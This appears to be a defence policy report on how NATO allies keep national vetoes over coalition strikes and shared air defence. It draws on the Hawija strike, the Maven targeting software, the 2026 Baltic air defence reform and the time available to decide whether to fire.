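The officer's power to refuse a strike is stronger than their access to information about it. National representatives "should" have access to any proposed or agreed target study or list at the level where they work. But a target list does not contain all the intelligence behind it, and even the finished files are shared on a strict need-to-know basis.

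A small ally can have an unrestricted right to refuse a strike and still depend on the country proposing it for the facts. NATO derives its target database mainly from a United States database and uses the American method for estimating collateral damage. The states that use a weapon typically keep its technical data, and NATO relies on its members for some of the calculations.

### Kosovo and Libya

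In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. The North Atlantic Council approved the campaign in broad terms, and the larger allies also reviewed sensitive targets one by one. France objected to some targets in Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing there. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, complained afterwards that a country flying a small share of the missions could restrict the Americans, who flew most of them.

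France's refusals therefore kept all the allies from striking some targets. They probably had this effect more because of politics than procedure. The United States could have bombed the bridges without French aircraft, but it needed French support to keep the alliance together.

The United States also planned missions by its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles separately from the missions it shared with the allies, who could hardly object to strikes they did not know about. The French defence ministry later complained that some operations had run outside NATO's framework.

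In Libya in 2011, governments mostly used vetoes to limit their own part. Germany abstained from the UN Security Council vote authorising force and kept its aircraft out of the campaign, but did not block the NATO mission. The Netherlands sent F-16s to patrol the no-fly zone but did not let them bomb ground targets. Fewer than ten of NATO's 28 members carried out strikes. Their red card holders at the air operations centre in Italy checked the targets assigned to their countries' aircraft, and planners could give a refused target to a country that would accept it.

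Governments have released few details of individual refusals in either war, so outsiders cannot count how many refused targets another ally later attacked. Still, the two cases suggest that to stop a strike altogether, and not just keep its own pilots out of it, a government must object at the political level and be an ally whose support the others need.

### Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s flying for a coalition under American operational leadership bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in an industrial zone in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The factory held more explosives than the Dutch had expected, and these set off a second explosion that levelled the industrial zone and destroyed part of the nearest residential district. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament, puts the number of civilians killed at 70 or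 more. *Committee Sorgdrager*, an article by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in the town, puts it at 85 or more.

The independent Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025) traces the Hawija target through six phases similar to NATO's. A working group, a coordination board and an approval board all handled the target before final approval. Two Dutch officers had a mandate to hold the red card, which gave the Netherlands a veto over the strike. The timing of the attack also changed during the Dutch stage of the process, so the Dutch had some influence over how the strike would run.

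The Dutch team at the command centre in Qatar did not have the staff to use the veto well. According to NL Times, the commission found that the team was severely understaffed and had too few intelligence experts and legal advisers to assess the American intelligence independently. NATO's later doctrine assumes a national approval authority has such advisers. Without them, the officer can check that the paperwork is complete and that the estimate falls within Dutch limits, but not whether the estimate is right.

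The estimate of civilian deaths was weak because it left out secondary explosions, the main danger in striking a bomb factory. In a 2020 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member recounted that planners had worked for hours to bring the expected number of civilian deaths down to zero, although the effect of secondary explosions was practically impossible to estimate. A red card holder who saw only the final figure would have concluded that the strike met the strictest possible limit.

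The commission found that the Dutch military knew about the large quantity of explosives and the potential for significant civilian casualties, and went ahead anyway, NL Times reported. According to PAX, the commission also concluded that the Netherlands could and should have known that people lived in the area. The officers in Qatar could have asked, without any secret source, what would happen if a building full of explosives blew up near houses.

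The commission also examined what the partners knew and shared, including how they handled intelligence from the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands is not a member, and PAX reports that the commission found the Dutch had too little access to their partners' intelligence. More access might not have been enough, because the American intelligence that the Dutch relied on proved incomplete and inaccurate. An independent check would have had to catch errors in the American material as well as gaps in what the Americans passed on.

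Once the Hawija mission was under way, nobody could make up for a poor decision at headquarters. Jeanine Hennis, then the Dutch defence minister, had told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the attack over concerns about the risks. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the commission found this was wrong, because the weapons were deployed remotely and the pilot had no say.

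The Dutch were also slow to learn from the strike. According to NL Times, the pilots saw the enormous explosion and suspected civilian deaths, but the detachment commander left the suspicion out of his after-action report; he said he would have included it only if he had been certain. On 9 June the minister and her senior staff watched a compilation of footage of the destruction. The commission later concluded that it must have been clear to them that civilians had almost certainly died, yet the public learned of the 70 deaths only in 2019, from the Dutch outlets NOS and NRC. A red card holder deciding on the next bomb factory would have needed to know about the civilian deaths within days.

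In 2025 the ministry found footage that it had described to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija as overwritten. After viewing it, the commission kept its main conclusion that intelligence was missing and risks were knowingly accepted. An addendum in January 2026 confirmed that the Dutch intelligence position in Iraq had been structurally inadequate. The government has apologised for the consequences of the strike but still considers it lawful.

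Hawija is therefore an imperfect test of whether a veto works without independent information. Better intelligence would have helped, but the Dutch also accepted a risk they could see. A refusal might not have saved anyone either, since the coalition could have assigned the strike on the factory to another member's aircraft.

The Dutch *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) found that F-16s attacked a building in Mosul in 2016 that was a legitimate military target on the information available at the time. The Netherlands depended on its coalition partners for the intelligence, which gave no reason to suspect that civilians were in or near the building. But civilians lived there, and the planners had mistaken two adjoining buildings for one. A diligent red card holder with a full set of advisers would probably have approved the strike, because the target file already contained the mistake.

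A state could refuse every target that it cannot verify for itself, but checking them all would be expensive. The Dutch used weapons more than 2,100 times during their two periods in the campaign, which together lasted less than three years, or about twice a day. Checking each target independently would have required drones, analysts and local sources that the Netherlands did not have in Iraq. It could more realistically have checked only the minority of targets that were dangerous to strike, such as those full of explosives or close to homes, and refused any it could not verify.

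### Shared software that recommends targets

In March 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for SACEUR's command. The software combines data from many sources on one screen and uses artificial intelligence to support intelligence work, targeting and planning. It does not fire weapons, and a NATO commander still approves the targets, but it can change how many targets reach a red card holder, how quickly, and with what evidence.

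When NATO announced the purchase, it did not say how many proposals a reviewer would face. The best public figures are for the American army. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that a targeting officer using Maven could sign off up to 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Those figures do not describe a coalition headquarters, where several officers may need to look at the same target. But at the faster pace, a Dutch team as small as the one in Qatar would have reviewed more targets in a morning than Dutch pilots attacked in a month.

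Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Newer software may well be more accurate, but a reviewer would still need to know how it performs on this type of target in this weather, because a score from a desert exercise is a poor guide to performance in a snow-covered village.

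The public accounts do not establish whether a national officer can inspect the basis of a recommendation in NATO's version. Existing doctrine gives national representatives access to target studies and lists, and it requires the staff to examine the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind a target. But it does not provide for an ally to see the original sensor data, the software's confidence in its identification or the alternatives it ranked lower. The United States may refuse to share some of this to protect its sources, and Palantir may want to protect its product.

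Suppose the software recommends a warehouse as a target because a drone image and an intercepted message both point to it. The red card holder would want to know when the drone took the picture and whether the analyst who interpreted the message had already seen the picture. If the analyst had, the two sources are not really independent. If the screen shows only the warehouse and a high score, the officer can't check either point. Reviewers may also defer to a machine's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias.

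Adding national reviewers does not necessarily solve this. If officers from five countries use the same display, fed by the same American database, they may all approve the same mistake. Their five approvals then provide little more protection than one. The Mosul buildings would have passed such a review if the shared database had listed them as one.

Software could also make a veto easier to use. It could mark every target where expected casualties exceed a country's limit, retrieve the images behind a recommendation, and show the officer what has changed since the last review. A small team might then spend its time on the doubtful targets, perhaps ten in a hundred. Each government's own officers would have to set the criteria for "doubtful", or the software would determine which targets a person examines properly.

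NATO has a rule for a similar problem in cyber operations. States keep control of their own cyber weapons and may withhold the details from NATO's staff, but they must provide the minimum information needed for a legal review. Allies could apply the same rule to software recommendations and agree on the minimum, such as the age and type of each source and the known error rate. A red card holder who did not receive this information would have a clear reason to refuse, though the commander could still offer the target to an ally that asks fewer questions.

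## Who holds the decision to fire in shared air defence?

On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 flying from a Lithuanian air base shot down a Ukrainian drone that had strayed over Estonia. Estonia, Romania and NATO's commanders each had a claim to decide whether to fire. A red card holder, the officer who can veto their country's part in a strike, may have days to consult the capital about a target such as a bridge, but a drone can cross Estonia in an hour or two.

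NATO rewrote its arrangements for shared air defence during 2026 and kept most of the details secret. Judging by the public statements, commanders seem to have gained authority to fire without first consulting a national government. They already had some of that authority, and states can still restrict their own aircraft.

### One country's radar, another country's missile

NATO (2025) describes its Integrated Air and Missile Defence System as a network of national and NATO sensors, command posts and weapons under SACEUR's authority. Member states own most of the radars, fighters and missile batteries.

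Suppose a radar in Estonia picks up a small object coming from the east. Operators at a control centre check it against flight plans, transponder signals and radio calls. If they can't identify it, one of NATO's three Combined Air Operations Centres can order fighters into the air. The centre chooses which air base they leave from, according to NATO (2026). Uedem in Germany covers the airspace north of the Alps, Torrejón in Spain covers the south, and Bodø in Norway covers the Nordic region and the Arctic. A controller on the ground guides the pilots to the object, and they report what they see. Whoever holds engagement authority then decides whether the pilots may fire.

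Missile batteries can use the same network. If one ally's radar supplies a precise enough track, another ally's battery may be able to fire at an object that its own radar can't yet detect. This matters most against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and can pass through several countries' radar coverage. NATO's defences intercepted Iranian missiles over the eastern Mediterranean and Türkiye on four days in March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Atlantic Alliance in the air*.

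Sharing a track does not determine who may fire at it, and allies also keep fighters on alert under national orders. On 22 January 2026, when Russian aircraft flew near NATO airspace, Sweden and Finland sent up fighters on their own authority, while NATO's air operations centre at Uedem sent up Italian ones. Defence Industry Europe's *Allied air forces demonstrate sustained NATO air policing across eastern flank* presents this as a sign that the allies work well together. The response also meant that pilots from three countries were responding to the same Russian flight under at least two chains of command.

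### Policing and defence

Air policing is a peacetime task. Fighters take off to identify an aircraft that has broken the rules or stopped answering the radio, then escort it away, or help it if it is in trouble. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighters of their own, so other allies have taken turns policing their skies since 2004.

Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, described the policing mission as a form of deterrence in which pilots intercept and escort intruders, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Pilots need little authority to do this, and they may also defend themselves. But they need separate permission to shoot down an intruder that is not attacking them, and governments have generally been reluctant to give it in advance.

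*Sense, Make Sense, Act* (Hinds, 2026) treats air policing as law enforcement and air defence as warfighting. Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, an American, runs NATO's Allied Air Command under SACEUR. In air defence, commanders must be ready to destroy aircraft, drones and missiles that threaten allied territory, so they need to know beforehand who may order a shot and under what conditions.

An intruding aircraft is still not automatically a target. In September 2025, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace, and allied jets escorted them out. Jaak Tarien, a former head of the Estonian air force, still thinks escorting them out was right. In ERR News' *Former Air Force chief*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he says he expects pilots under the new mission also to hold their fire if they see no immediate military threat.

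Tarien also explains why one drone in peacetime can be harder to deal with than many in war. While civilian aircraft are flying, a slow object on the radar might be a man in a Cessna with his son on board. A radar track alone can't rule that out, so someone has to identify the object by other means. In wartime a government can close its airspace, and its forces can then treat anything that moves as a target. Moving authority from a minister to an officer removes the need for a telephone call, but the officer still has to identify the object.

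### What NATO changed in 2026

The reform stems from the night of 9–10 September 2025, when Russian drones crossed into Poland and Dutch F-35s under NATO command shot down several of them. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, which sent more aircraft and air defences to the eastern flank. By February 2026, officials were planning to make this effort permanent and to replace air policing with air defence, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *NATO prepares large-scale air defense reform*.

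In March General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, told the United States Senate that the alliance was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades and should finish by the summer. DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the new plan would change.

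Sources give the plan two numbers. Hinds wrote in April that NATO was rewriting Standing Defence Plan 11000, but he later spoke to journalists of "Standing Defense Plan 12000", according to Centrum.cz's *Střela za víc než milion dolarů na dron za desítky tisíc*. Plan 11000 is therefore the old plan, and 12000 is most likely its replacement, though NATO has not publicly confirmed this. Altman (2026), in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*, reported that Hinds was putting a new plan into effect by mid-September.

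NATO's leaders agreed at their Ankara summit in July 2026 to turn Baltic Air Policing into an air defence mission. Ämari in Estonia, until then an auxiliary to the Lithuanian base at Šiauliai, became a full NATO operational air base. The switch took effect in August, Lithuania's defence ministry said in Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). The ministry said the fighters now belonged to the same wider mission as ground-based missiles, sensors and command posts, so NATO could move defences more quickly to where it needed them. NATO says it upgraded air policing across the whole alliance during 2026 and that SACEUR is responsible for conducting the new mission.

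Governments have not published the powers that SACEUR asked for or received. In his April article, Hinds outlined what the military wanted. Under the heading "Permission Curve", he in effect asked for pre-delegation, arguing that modern war moves too fast for "burdensome political approval cycles during an engagement" and that NATO should adapt its rules of engagement and political approval so that units in the field could act.

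### Did authority move from the capitals to SACEUR?

According to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, an article in a defence trade publication, firing under the old air policing mandate was a national political decision that officials had to arrange case by case. Under the new air defence mandate, engagement authority sits with SACEUR and passes down through Uedem to the cockpit.

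Statements by Baltic leaders support much of this. LB.ua's *НАТО змінює місію повітряного патрулювання Балтії на місію протиповітряної оборони* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Reuters, reports Nausėda as saying that the new mandate gives SACEUR wider powers, and Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, as saying that Uedem would now decide directly on intercepting or destroying targets. Pevkur also told the Estonian broadcaster that pilots no longer needed to contact "the capital". According to his description in *ՆԱՏՕ-ի կործանիչներին թույլատրվել է Բալթյան երկրների երկնքում խոցել անվտանգությանը սպառնացող ռազմական օդանավերը*, from Azatutyun, Radio Free Europe's Armenian service, the command centre gives an instruction after the object is detected, for example by radar. The pilot then identifies the object and can fire once it is clear that the shot will cause little or no damage below.

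Pevkur was more guarded with the newspaper Postimees. ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026) reports him saying that the main difference was in the authorities granted to SACEUR and to the pilots, but that he could not go into the details. When an interviewer asked Tarien whether political approval was no longer needed, he said he assumed so but could not confirm or refute it, and that he expected the exact chain of command to stay secret. NATO's page on the new mission does not mention engagement authority or caveats.

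Judging by statements from a serving defence minister and a president, the claim is broadly right about the direction of the change. But "from capitals to SACEUR" doesn't distinguish between the powers of two governments. Estonia has a say because the drone is in its airspace, and Romania has one because the pilot is Romanian. Pevkur speaks for Estonia, and he may be describing its advance consent to shots in its airspace. He can't give up Romania's right to restrict a Romanian jet. Großwald itself notes that nations may still attach caveats to their aircraft.

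The word "moved" also suggests that commanders had no such authority before Ankara. The shoot-downs in May and June show otherwise.

### Who authorised the shoot-downs?

Allied fighters on the Baltic mission had never fired in 22 years. Between May and September 2026 they shot down at least three drones.

| Date | Place | Aircraft | Mission at the time | What officials said about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
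| 19 May | Estonia | Romanian F-16 | Air policing | SACEUR: authority delegated to the lowest tactical level |
| 8 June | Latvia | French Rafale | Air policing | Latvia's defence minister: NATO command decided |
| 15 September | Lithuania | Italian fighter | Air defence | Lithuania's defence ministry described the mission but did not name a decision-maker |

Within hours of the Estonian case, SACEUR Grynkewich told a press conference that the defence design had worked exactly as it should, because authorities "are delegated down to the lowest tactical level" (NATO, 2026). He said the move from policing to air defence would come over the following months. He was therefore describing delegated authority to fire while the mission was still officially a policing one.

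On this evidence, a commander in the NATO chain of command most likely permitted the shot, or the pilot took it under conditions commanders had already set. Nobody has said publicly which officer it was. Estonia must also have accepted such shots, perhaps in a standing agreement or by telephone while the drone was in the air. Romania must at least have left its pilot free to fire. Grynkewich's remark is consistent with all of these versions.

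The public account of the Latvian case is shorter. According to Großwald, Latvia's defence minister said that NATO command made the decision to fire. That probably rules out a Latvian minister giving the final order, but Latvia or France could have given permission in advance.

The Ankara decision therefore seems to have turned something commanders could already do in some cases into a general rule. The Dutch aircraft that fired over Poland in September 2025 were also under NATO command, which supports this reading. Großwald similarly writes that the mandate caught up with what the mission had begun doing "by exception". But the earlier delegation may have covered only drones, and NATO may have extended it to crewed military aircraft in Ankara. Azatutyun reports that pilots may now fire at both if they threaten security. Such an extension would be a large change, because killing a Russian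 pilot could start a war.

Großwald concludes that responsibility for a misidentification over Vilnius would now fall to NATO's military command, not to a national government. That may be true of the chain of orders, but the public would probably still hold governments responsible. If an Italian jet shot down a Cessna over Lithuania, both Lithuanians and Italians would want to know why their governments had agreed to the rules.

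### The law of the state below, and of the state that sent the pilot

A state controls the airspace above its territory, so an allied pilot needs its consent to use force there. Estonia, for example, can let NATO commanders decide whether to use force only if Estonian law allows it.

Fragments of Russian drones fell on Romania from 2023, during attacks on Ukrainian ports across the Danube. Romania had to change its law because its peacetime rules gave the armed forces no clear permission to shoot the drones down. Law 73 of 2025, on military missions and operations on Romanian territory in peacetime, allows the use of weapons against drones that enter without permission and, as a last resort, against crewed aircraft. Nationalist politicians attacked its provisions for allied forces operating in Romania as a surrender of sovereignty. The implementing rules of September 2025 require a higher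 level of decision for crewed aircraft than for drones.

A German pilot policing Romania's skies may have permission from Bucharest, but she is still bound by German law. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The ruling concerned German territory in peacetime, and lawyers can argue about how far it applies abroad, but no German government could simply promise SACEUR to ignore it. NATO has traditionally left decisions about hijacked civilian aircraft to a designated authority of the state they are flying over, partly because allies' laws on shooting them down differ so much.

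National law can also apply to sensors. In early 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, German crew members flew over Türkiye in NATO's AWACS radar aircraft. The government treated these as routine surveillance flights. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the government should have asked parliament first, because there were concrete grounds to expect that the crews would be drawn into fighting. The aircraft carried no weapons, but their role mattered because others might use their radar picture to shoot. An ally like A supplies only a radar to the shared network, but its own courts may not treat supplying radar data as separate from firing.

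### Two other ways to share air defence

The United States belongs to two other air defence partnerships that divide authority differently from NATO.

NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is a single command that the United States and Canada set up in the late 1950s. An American general leads it with a Canadian deputy, and the commander answers to both governments. Canadian and American officers work in the same chain of command to warn of attacks by air, space and sea and to control the airspace of both countries.

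Politicians took the decision in the best-known recent case. On 11 February 2023 an American F-22 assigned to NORAD shot down an unidentified object over Yukon, in northern Canada. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he had ordered it, and the White House said that President Joe Biden had authorised the American aircraft to take part. The host state and the state that owned the aircraft had therefore both consented at the highest level. They had time to do so because the object was drifting slowly, but they probably wouldn't have enough time with a cruise missile.

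The NORAD partnership does not give Canada a say in intercepting ballistic missiles. In 2004 Canada agreed that NORAD could pass its missile warnings to the American commands that run the interceptors, but in 2005 it declined to join the American programme for shooting the missiles down. A Canadian officer can therefore help to detect a missile heading for North America but has no say in whether to intercept it. In 2017 NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Pierre St-Amand, told a parliamentary committee in Ottawa that existing American policy was not to defend Canada against such a missile. By staying out of the programme, Canada had avoided responsibility for the decision to fire but had also lost any right to request an interception. In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney reopened the matter by confirming that his government was discussing a part in Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's planned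 missile shield. Those talks moved Canada away from its 2005 refusal but did not settle what authority it would have over an interceptor.

Japan and the United States exchange missile warnings and coordinate their air defences at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo, but neither commands the other's forces. When Japan created a joint operations command in 2025 and the United States began upgrading its headquarters in the country, the Japanese government insisted that the two chains of command would stay independent.

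Japanese law governs when a Japanese ship may fire. It allows pre-delegation against a missile falling towards Japan, since the defence minister can issue an order in advance under guidelines that the prime minister has approved. Firing at a missile aimed at American forces elsewhere is harder to authorise. Under a 2015 change in the law, Japan may use force to defend a close partner if an attack on that partner threatens Japan's own survival, there is no other suitable means, and Japan uses no more force than necessary. In 2017 the defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, told parliament that a North Korean attack on the American island of Guam might qualify. No commander at sea could make that judgement in the few minutes that a missile is in flight, so the Japanese government would need to have decided before the launch.

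| | NATO in Europe | NORAD | United States and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | SACEUR, over forces that states assign | One commander answering to two governments | Two separate national chains |
| Who permits fire | NATO commanders, within each state's caveats and the host's law | The joint chain under both governments; for ballistic missiles, the United States alone | Each government, for its own forces |
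| Effect of a refusal | That state's forces drop out and another ally may fire | Either government can keep its own forces out; Canada has no say over American interceptors | That state's forces drop out and the partner may fire |

The Japanese arrangement protects a national veto best, since no foreign officer can give an order that would need a red card to block it. But it makes coordination harder, because two ships under separate commands may both fire at one missile and let the next one through. It also suits two partners better than NATO's 32 allies. If every ally on the eastern flank kept an entirely separate chain of command, an intruder flying from Estonia to Poland would pass through airspace controlled by four of them.

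### Should allies give up their caveats?

In 2025, after the incursions into Poland and Estonia, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and American officials pressed members to loosen their caveats on air defence forces. The Baltic states illustrate the argument. European Pravda counts a little over a dozen fighters there, from three allies and at two bases. If one contingent is not allowed to fire at drones, commanders at Uedem have to send aircraft from the other base, which may be farther away. And because contingents change every four months, a drone that a pilot could have shot down in May might get through in September if the new jets come from a country with stricter rules. If Russia learned of the difference, it could time an incursion for that rotation.

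Afghanistan is the usual example of the problems caveats cause. Allies there placed dozens of them on their troops. Germany, for instance, kept most of its soldiers in the relatively quiet north while American, British, Canadian and Dutch troops fought in the south. Commanders had to remember which units they could move and which could fight at night, and the allies with the heaviest losses resented those that did not share the risk. At the Riga summit in 2006, members agreed to help one another in emergencies whatever their caveats, but many caveats remained.

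David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, in *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), explain why pressure from allies had so little effect. They compared how governments controlled their contingents and found that domestic political institutions accounted for much of the difference. Coalition governments tended to impose tighter restrictions, because parties that disagreed about the war could often agree only on a limited version of it. Where a president or the leader of a single-party government decided alone, the restrictions depended more on what that leader wanted. Pressure from allies, such as a speech by NATO's secretary general, did not change which parties governed in Berlin or The Hague.

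Auerswald and Saideman also show that caveats were one of several means of control. Governments chose which officers to send, gave them red cards, made them telephone home before certain operations, and decided what equipment they had. If NATO talked a government out of its written caveat, the government could still tell its commander to call first. For air defence this would be worse than the caveat, because planners at Uedem can plan around a restriction they know about, but would learn of a private instruction only when the pilot asked for time to make a call.

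The reply to Rutte is that states send forces because they can limit them. At the May 2026 press conference where Grynkewich praised the Estonian shoot-down, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, said that NATO has no army of its own and that nations keep sovereignty over the forces they provide. A government that could not forbid its pilots to fire at a crewed Russian jet might send no pilots, and the Baltic states would have fewer fighter jets to guard them. The German contingent in northern Afghanistan frustrated its allies, but the Bundestag might not have approved it without the caveats.

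This reply is stronger for an expedition than for the defence of NATO's own territory. Germany could have stayed out of Afghanistan, but it has promised by treaty to help defend Estonia, and its own security depends on its allies doing the same for it. A state that loses its caveats therefore has less reason to stay away from the Baltic mission, and a gap in the defences there would do more harm. Still, most of the 2026 incidents fell short of an armed attack, and in such incidents a government can reasonably fear that one hasty shot by its pilot will draw it into a war.

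Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that AI will make this bargaining harder. Allies adopt AI at different speeds and worry about sharing the data it needs, so their forces may find it harder to work together. Faster operations also leave allied leaders less time to consult, and an adversary could use AI to spread false information that divides them. He wrote before any of the Baltic shoot-downs, and his argument is mostly a forecast. But in the 2026 reform, NATO gave commanders more authority because it thought consultation took too long, which supports his point about time.

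Making caveats narrow and known in advance is a better aim than banning them, which would probably fail for the reasons Auerswald and Saideman give. Under a rule such as "no fire at crewed aircraft without approval from Rome", Uedem knows exactly what the Italian jets can do, and the jets are free to deal with drones. The rule still requires political approval for the shot most likely to start a war.

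### Authority to fire is not permission to automate

The published changes of 2026 concern which people may permit fire, and at what level. None of them authorises a weapon to select and engage targets by itself. In the procedure Pevkur described, people at the command centre give the instruction, and a pilot identifies the object before pressing the button. A country could accept all of this and still insist, like A, that a human approve every engagement.

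Hinds also separates the two matters. His "Permission Curve" covers rules of engagement and political approval, and his "Innovation Curve" covers artificial intelligence and automation as ways to speed up decisions. Grynkewich's plan for stopping a Russian invasion, which he outlined in October 2026, does include autonomous systems, according to Mint's *NATO’s Top Commander Lays Out Plan to Thwart a Russian Attack*. But that wartime plan does not change what a fighter pilot over Lithuania is permitted to do in peacetime.

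SACEUR's new authority could cover weapons that fire automatically, because the missile batteries now belong to the same air defence mission as the jets, and some have automatic modes for attacks that leave only seconds to react. Even then, the authority does not let SACEUR lift the limits that B has placed on its own battery.

C's position as the host is weaker. When an officer had to telephone C's capital before each shot, a minister could ask whether a person would make the final decision. Once C has agreed in advance that NATO commanders may permit fire over its territory, the officer no longer has to call, and the minister loses that chance to ask. If C wants a person to approve shots at objects that are not attacking, it has to make that a condition of its consent before the battery arrives.

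## What is left of a veto when there are only seconds to decide?

C can attach conditions before an allied battery arrives on its territory, and it might also want a telephone call when something is in the air. Whether there is time for a call depends on how fast the object flies, how far away the radar detects it, and how many others come with it. The timings below are illustrations for A, B and C, not measurements of a real system.

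### Minutes for a drone, seconds for a missile

A's radar detects an object 30 km from its target in C. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h would reach the target in 10 minutes, and a cruise missile flying at 800 km/h in 135 seconds.

The people deciding whether to fire have only part of that time. Assume that B must hit the object at least 5 km short of the target so that the wreckage doesn't fall on the target. The crews need 60 seconds to identify the object and 20 seconds to pass the track and the order between them. The interceptor then flies for 10 seconds.

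| | 180 km/h | 800 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from detection to target | 600 s | 135 s |
| Last 5 km, too late to intercept | −100 s | −23 s |
| Identification | −60 s | −60 s |
| Communication | −20 s | −20 s |
| Interceptor flight | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for the decision | 410 s | 22 s |

If it takes five minutes to reach a minister, explain the situation and get an answer, B's crew can consult one capital about the slow drone but not two in turn, because less than two minutes would remain after the first call. On these assumptions, there isn't time for even one call if the object flies faster than about 230 km/h. Twenty-two seconds may be enough for an officer who is already watching the screen and knows the rules, but not for anyone who needs a briefing.

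Earlier detection would leave time for the same call about the cruise missile, but the radar would have to detect it about 92 km from the target. That is difficult if the missile flies low, because the curve of the earth and the terrain hide it from ground-based radars.

The slow drone leaves nearly seven minutes for a decision only if it comes alone. If 200 drones arrive over ten minutes and four operators share them, each operator has 50 drones and 12 seconds for each decision. If each decision took 30 seconds, the four operators would get through only 80 drones in the ten minutes, and B would need ten operators for all 200. Calling a minister about each drone would take almost 17 hours.

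B could let an operator approve a whole formation at once. With 20 drones in each formation, the four operators would have about four minutes per formation. But if a light aircraft had strayed into the formation, the operator would have approved shooting it down too.

Colonel Tom Noble, deputy commander of the U.S. Army's air defence command for Europe and Africa, listed drone swarms and saturation attacks among the threats that are making defenders rethink engagement authority, according to EIN Presswire's *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe highlight the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (2026).

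### Deciding before the attack

When there is no time to consult a government during an attack, it can still exercise control through the permissions it gave earlier. The simplest limits are on the class of target, the area and the duration. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how American designers have used all three. The weapon compares what it senses with a library of approved targets and attacks only what matches. Designers also limit how large an area it may search and for how long.

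Air defence crews have a further setting, the weapons control status, with three levels:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

The difference between weapons free and weapons tight matters most for unidentified objects. A Cessna with a broken transponder is a permitted target under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

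The mode determines how much the machine does. In manual mode, the crew selects the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and ranks targets and prepares the shot, but waits for the crew's approval. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the crew stops it. The names and details vary between systems and software versions. According to CNAS, the US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis both have an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Both can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

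A battery can be in automatic mode under weapons tight, in which case the software decides what counts as "identified as hostile". The stricter status is then only as reliable as the software's classification. A's threshold amounts to a ban on automatic mode, B's allows it inside one area, and C's comes close to allowing it only under weapons hold.

Poland used an advance permission of this kind on 17 September 2026, though it gave the permission to pilots, not an automatic weapon. According to Großwald's *Poland Issues Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for Jet Drone at Border* (2026), the country's operational commander told F-16 pilots that they could fire on a fast-moving object once it entered Polish airspace. The object came down 4 km short of the border, near Yahodyn in Ukraine. An object flying at 800 km/h would cover that distance in 18 seconds, so the commander could not have waited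 until it crossed to start considering the order.

### Changing the settings and withdrawing permission

NATO has not published who controls each setting in its current air defence plan. The table's answers for A, B and C are inferences from NATO's general command rules and from American practice.

| Setting | Who can set it | How a state can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | B's government; the allied commander can narrow them | B orders its battery to stop engaging a class |
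| Area | B's government, within C's consent; the commander can shrink it | B shrinks the area, or C withdraws its consent |
| Duration | Whoever gives the permission | Let the permission expire, or end it early |
| Weapons control status | The air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority | B restricts its own battery to a stricter status |
| Mode | B's crew, on the commander's orders and within B's national limits | B orders its crew back to semi-automatic or manual |

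In American practice, a subordinate commander may put their own units under a tighter weapons control status than the one in force, but not a looser one.

B can withdraw permission most directly because it keeps full command of its battery. Its defence ministry can call the crew and forbid automatic mode. The order applies from the next shot, but it cannot stop an interceptor already in flight unless the crew can divert or destroy it.

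A can only stop supplying its radar data, which might make things worse, because B's battery could still fire using its own radar and its crew would have less information for telling a drone from a Cessna. C can withdraw its consent to automatic fire over its territory, but a diplomatic message may take hours to reach the battery as an order.

A safer arrangement would be a permission that ends every six hours unless a named officer renews it. A government that was out of contact, or whose governing parties were arguing, could then stop automatic fire by doing nothing. But the renewal might fail just as an attack began. American policy already requires something similar: weapons with autonomous functions must complete an engagement within the time their commanders and operators intended. If they can't, they must stop or request further input from an operator. Enforcing such a limit across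 several countries' equipment is partly a software problem.

### Does a limit set in advance count as control?

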